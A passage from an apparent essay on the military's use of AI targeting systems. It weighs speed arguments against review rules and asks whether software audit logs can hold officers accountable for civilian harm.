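The military defends such systems partly on grounds of speed. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". When a rocket crew is about to fire on a town or troops are pinned down, a ten-minute rule could lead to deaths, so any sensible version would need an exception. The argument is much weaker for a list of fixed targets at the start of a war whose date the attacker chose. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that its slower, more careful civilian-harm work had "enhanced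 our precision and accuracy".

Defenders can also say that structured software leaves a better record than phone calls and paper. A log can show which officer approved a target, which documents he opened and for how long, so an officer who spent four seconds on a file could not easily claim to have studied it. But the log doesn't record what he thought, and he may learn to click through every tab. It also has to reach someone willing to act on it, and the *New York Times* had to sue to obtain the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria.
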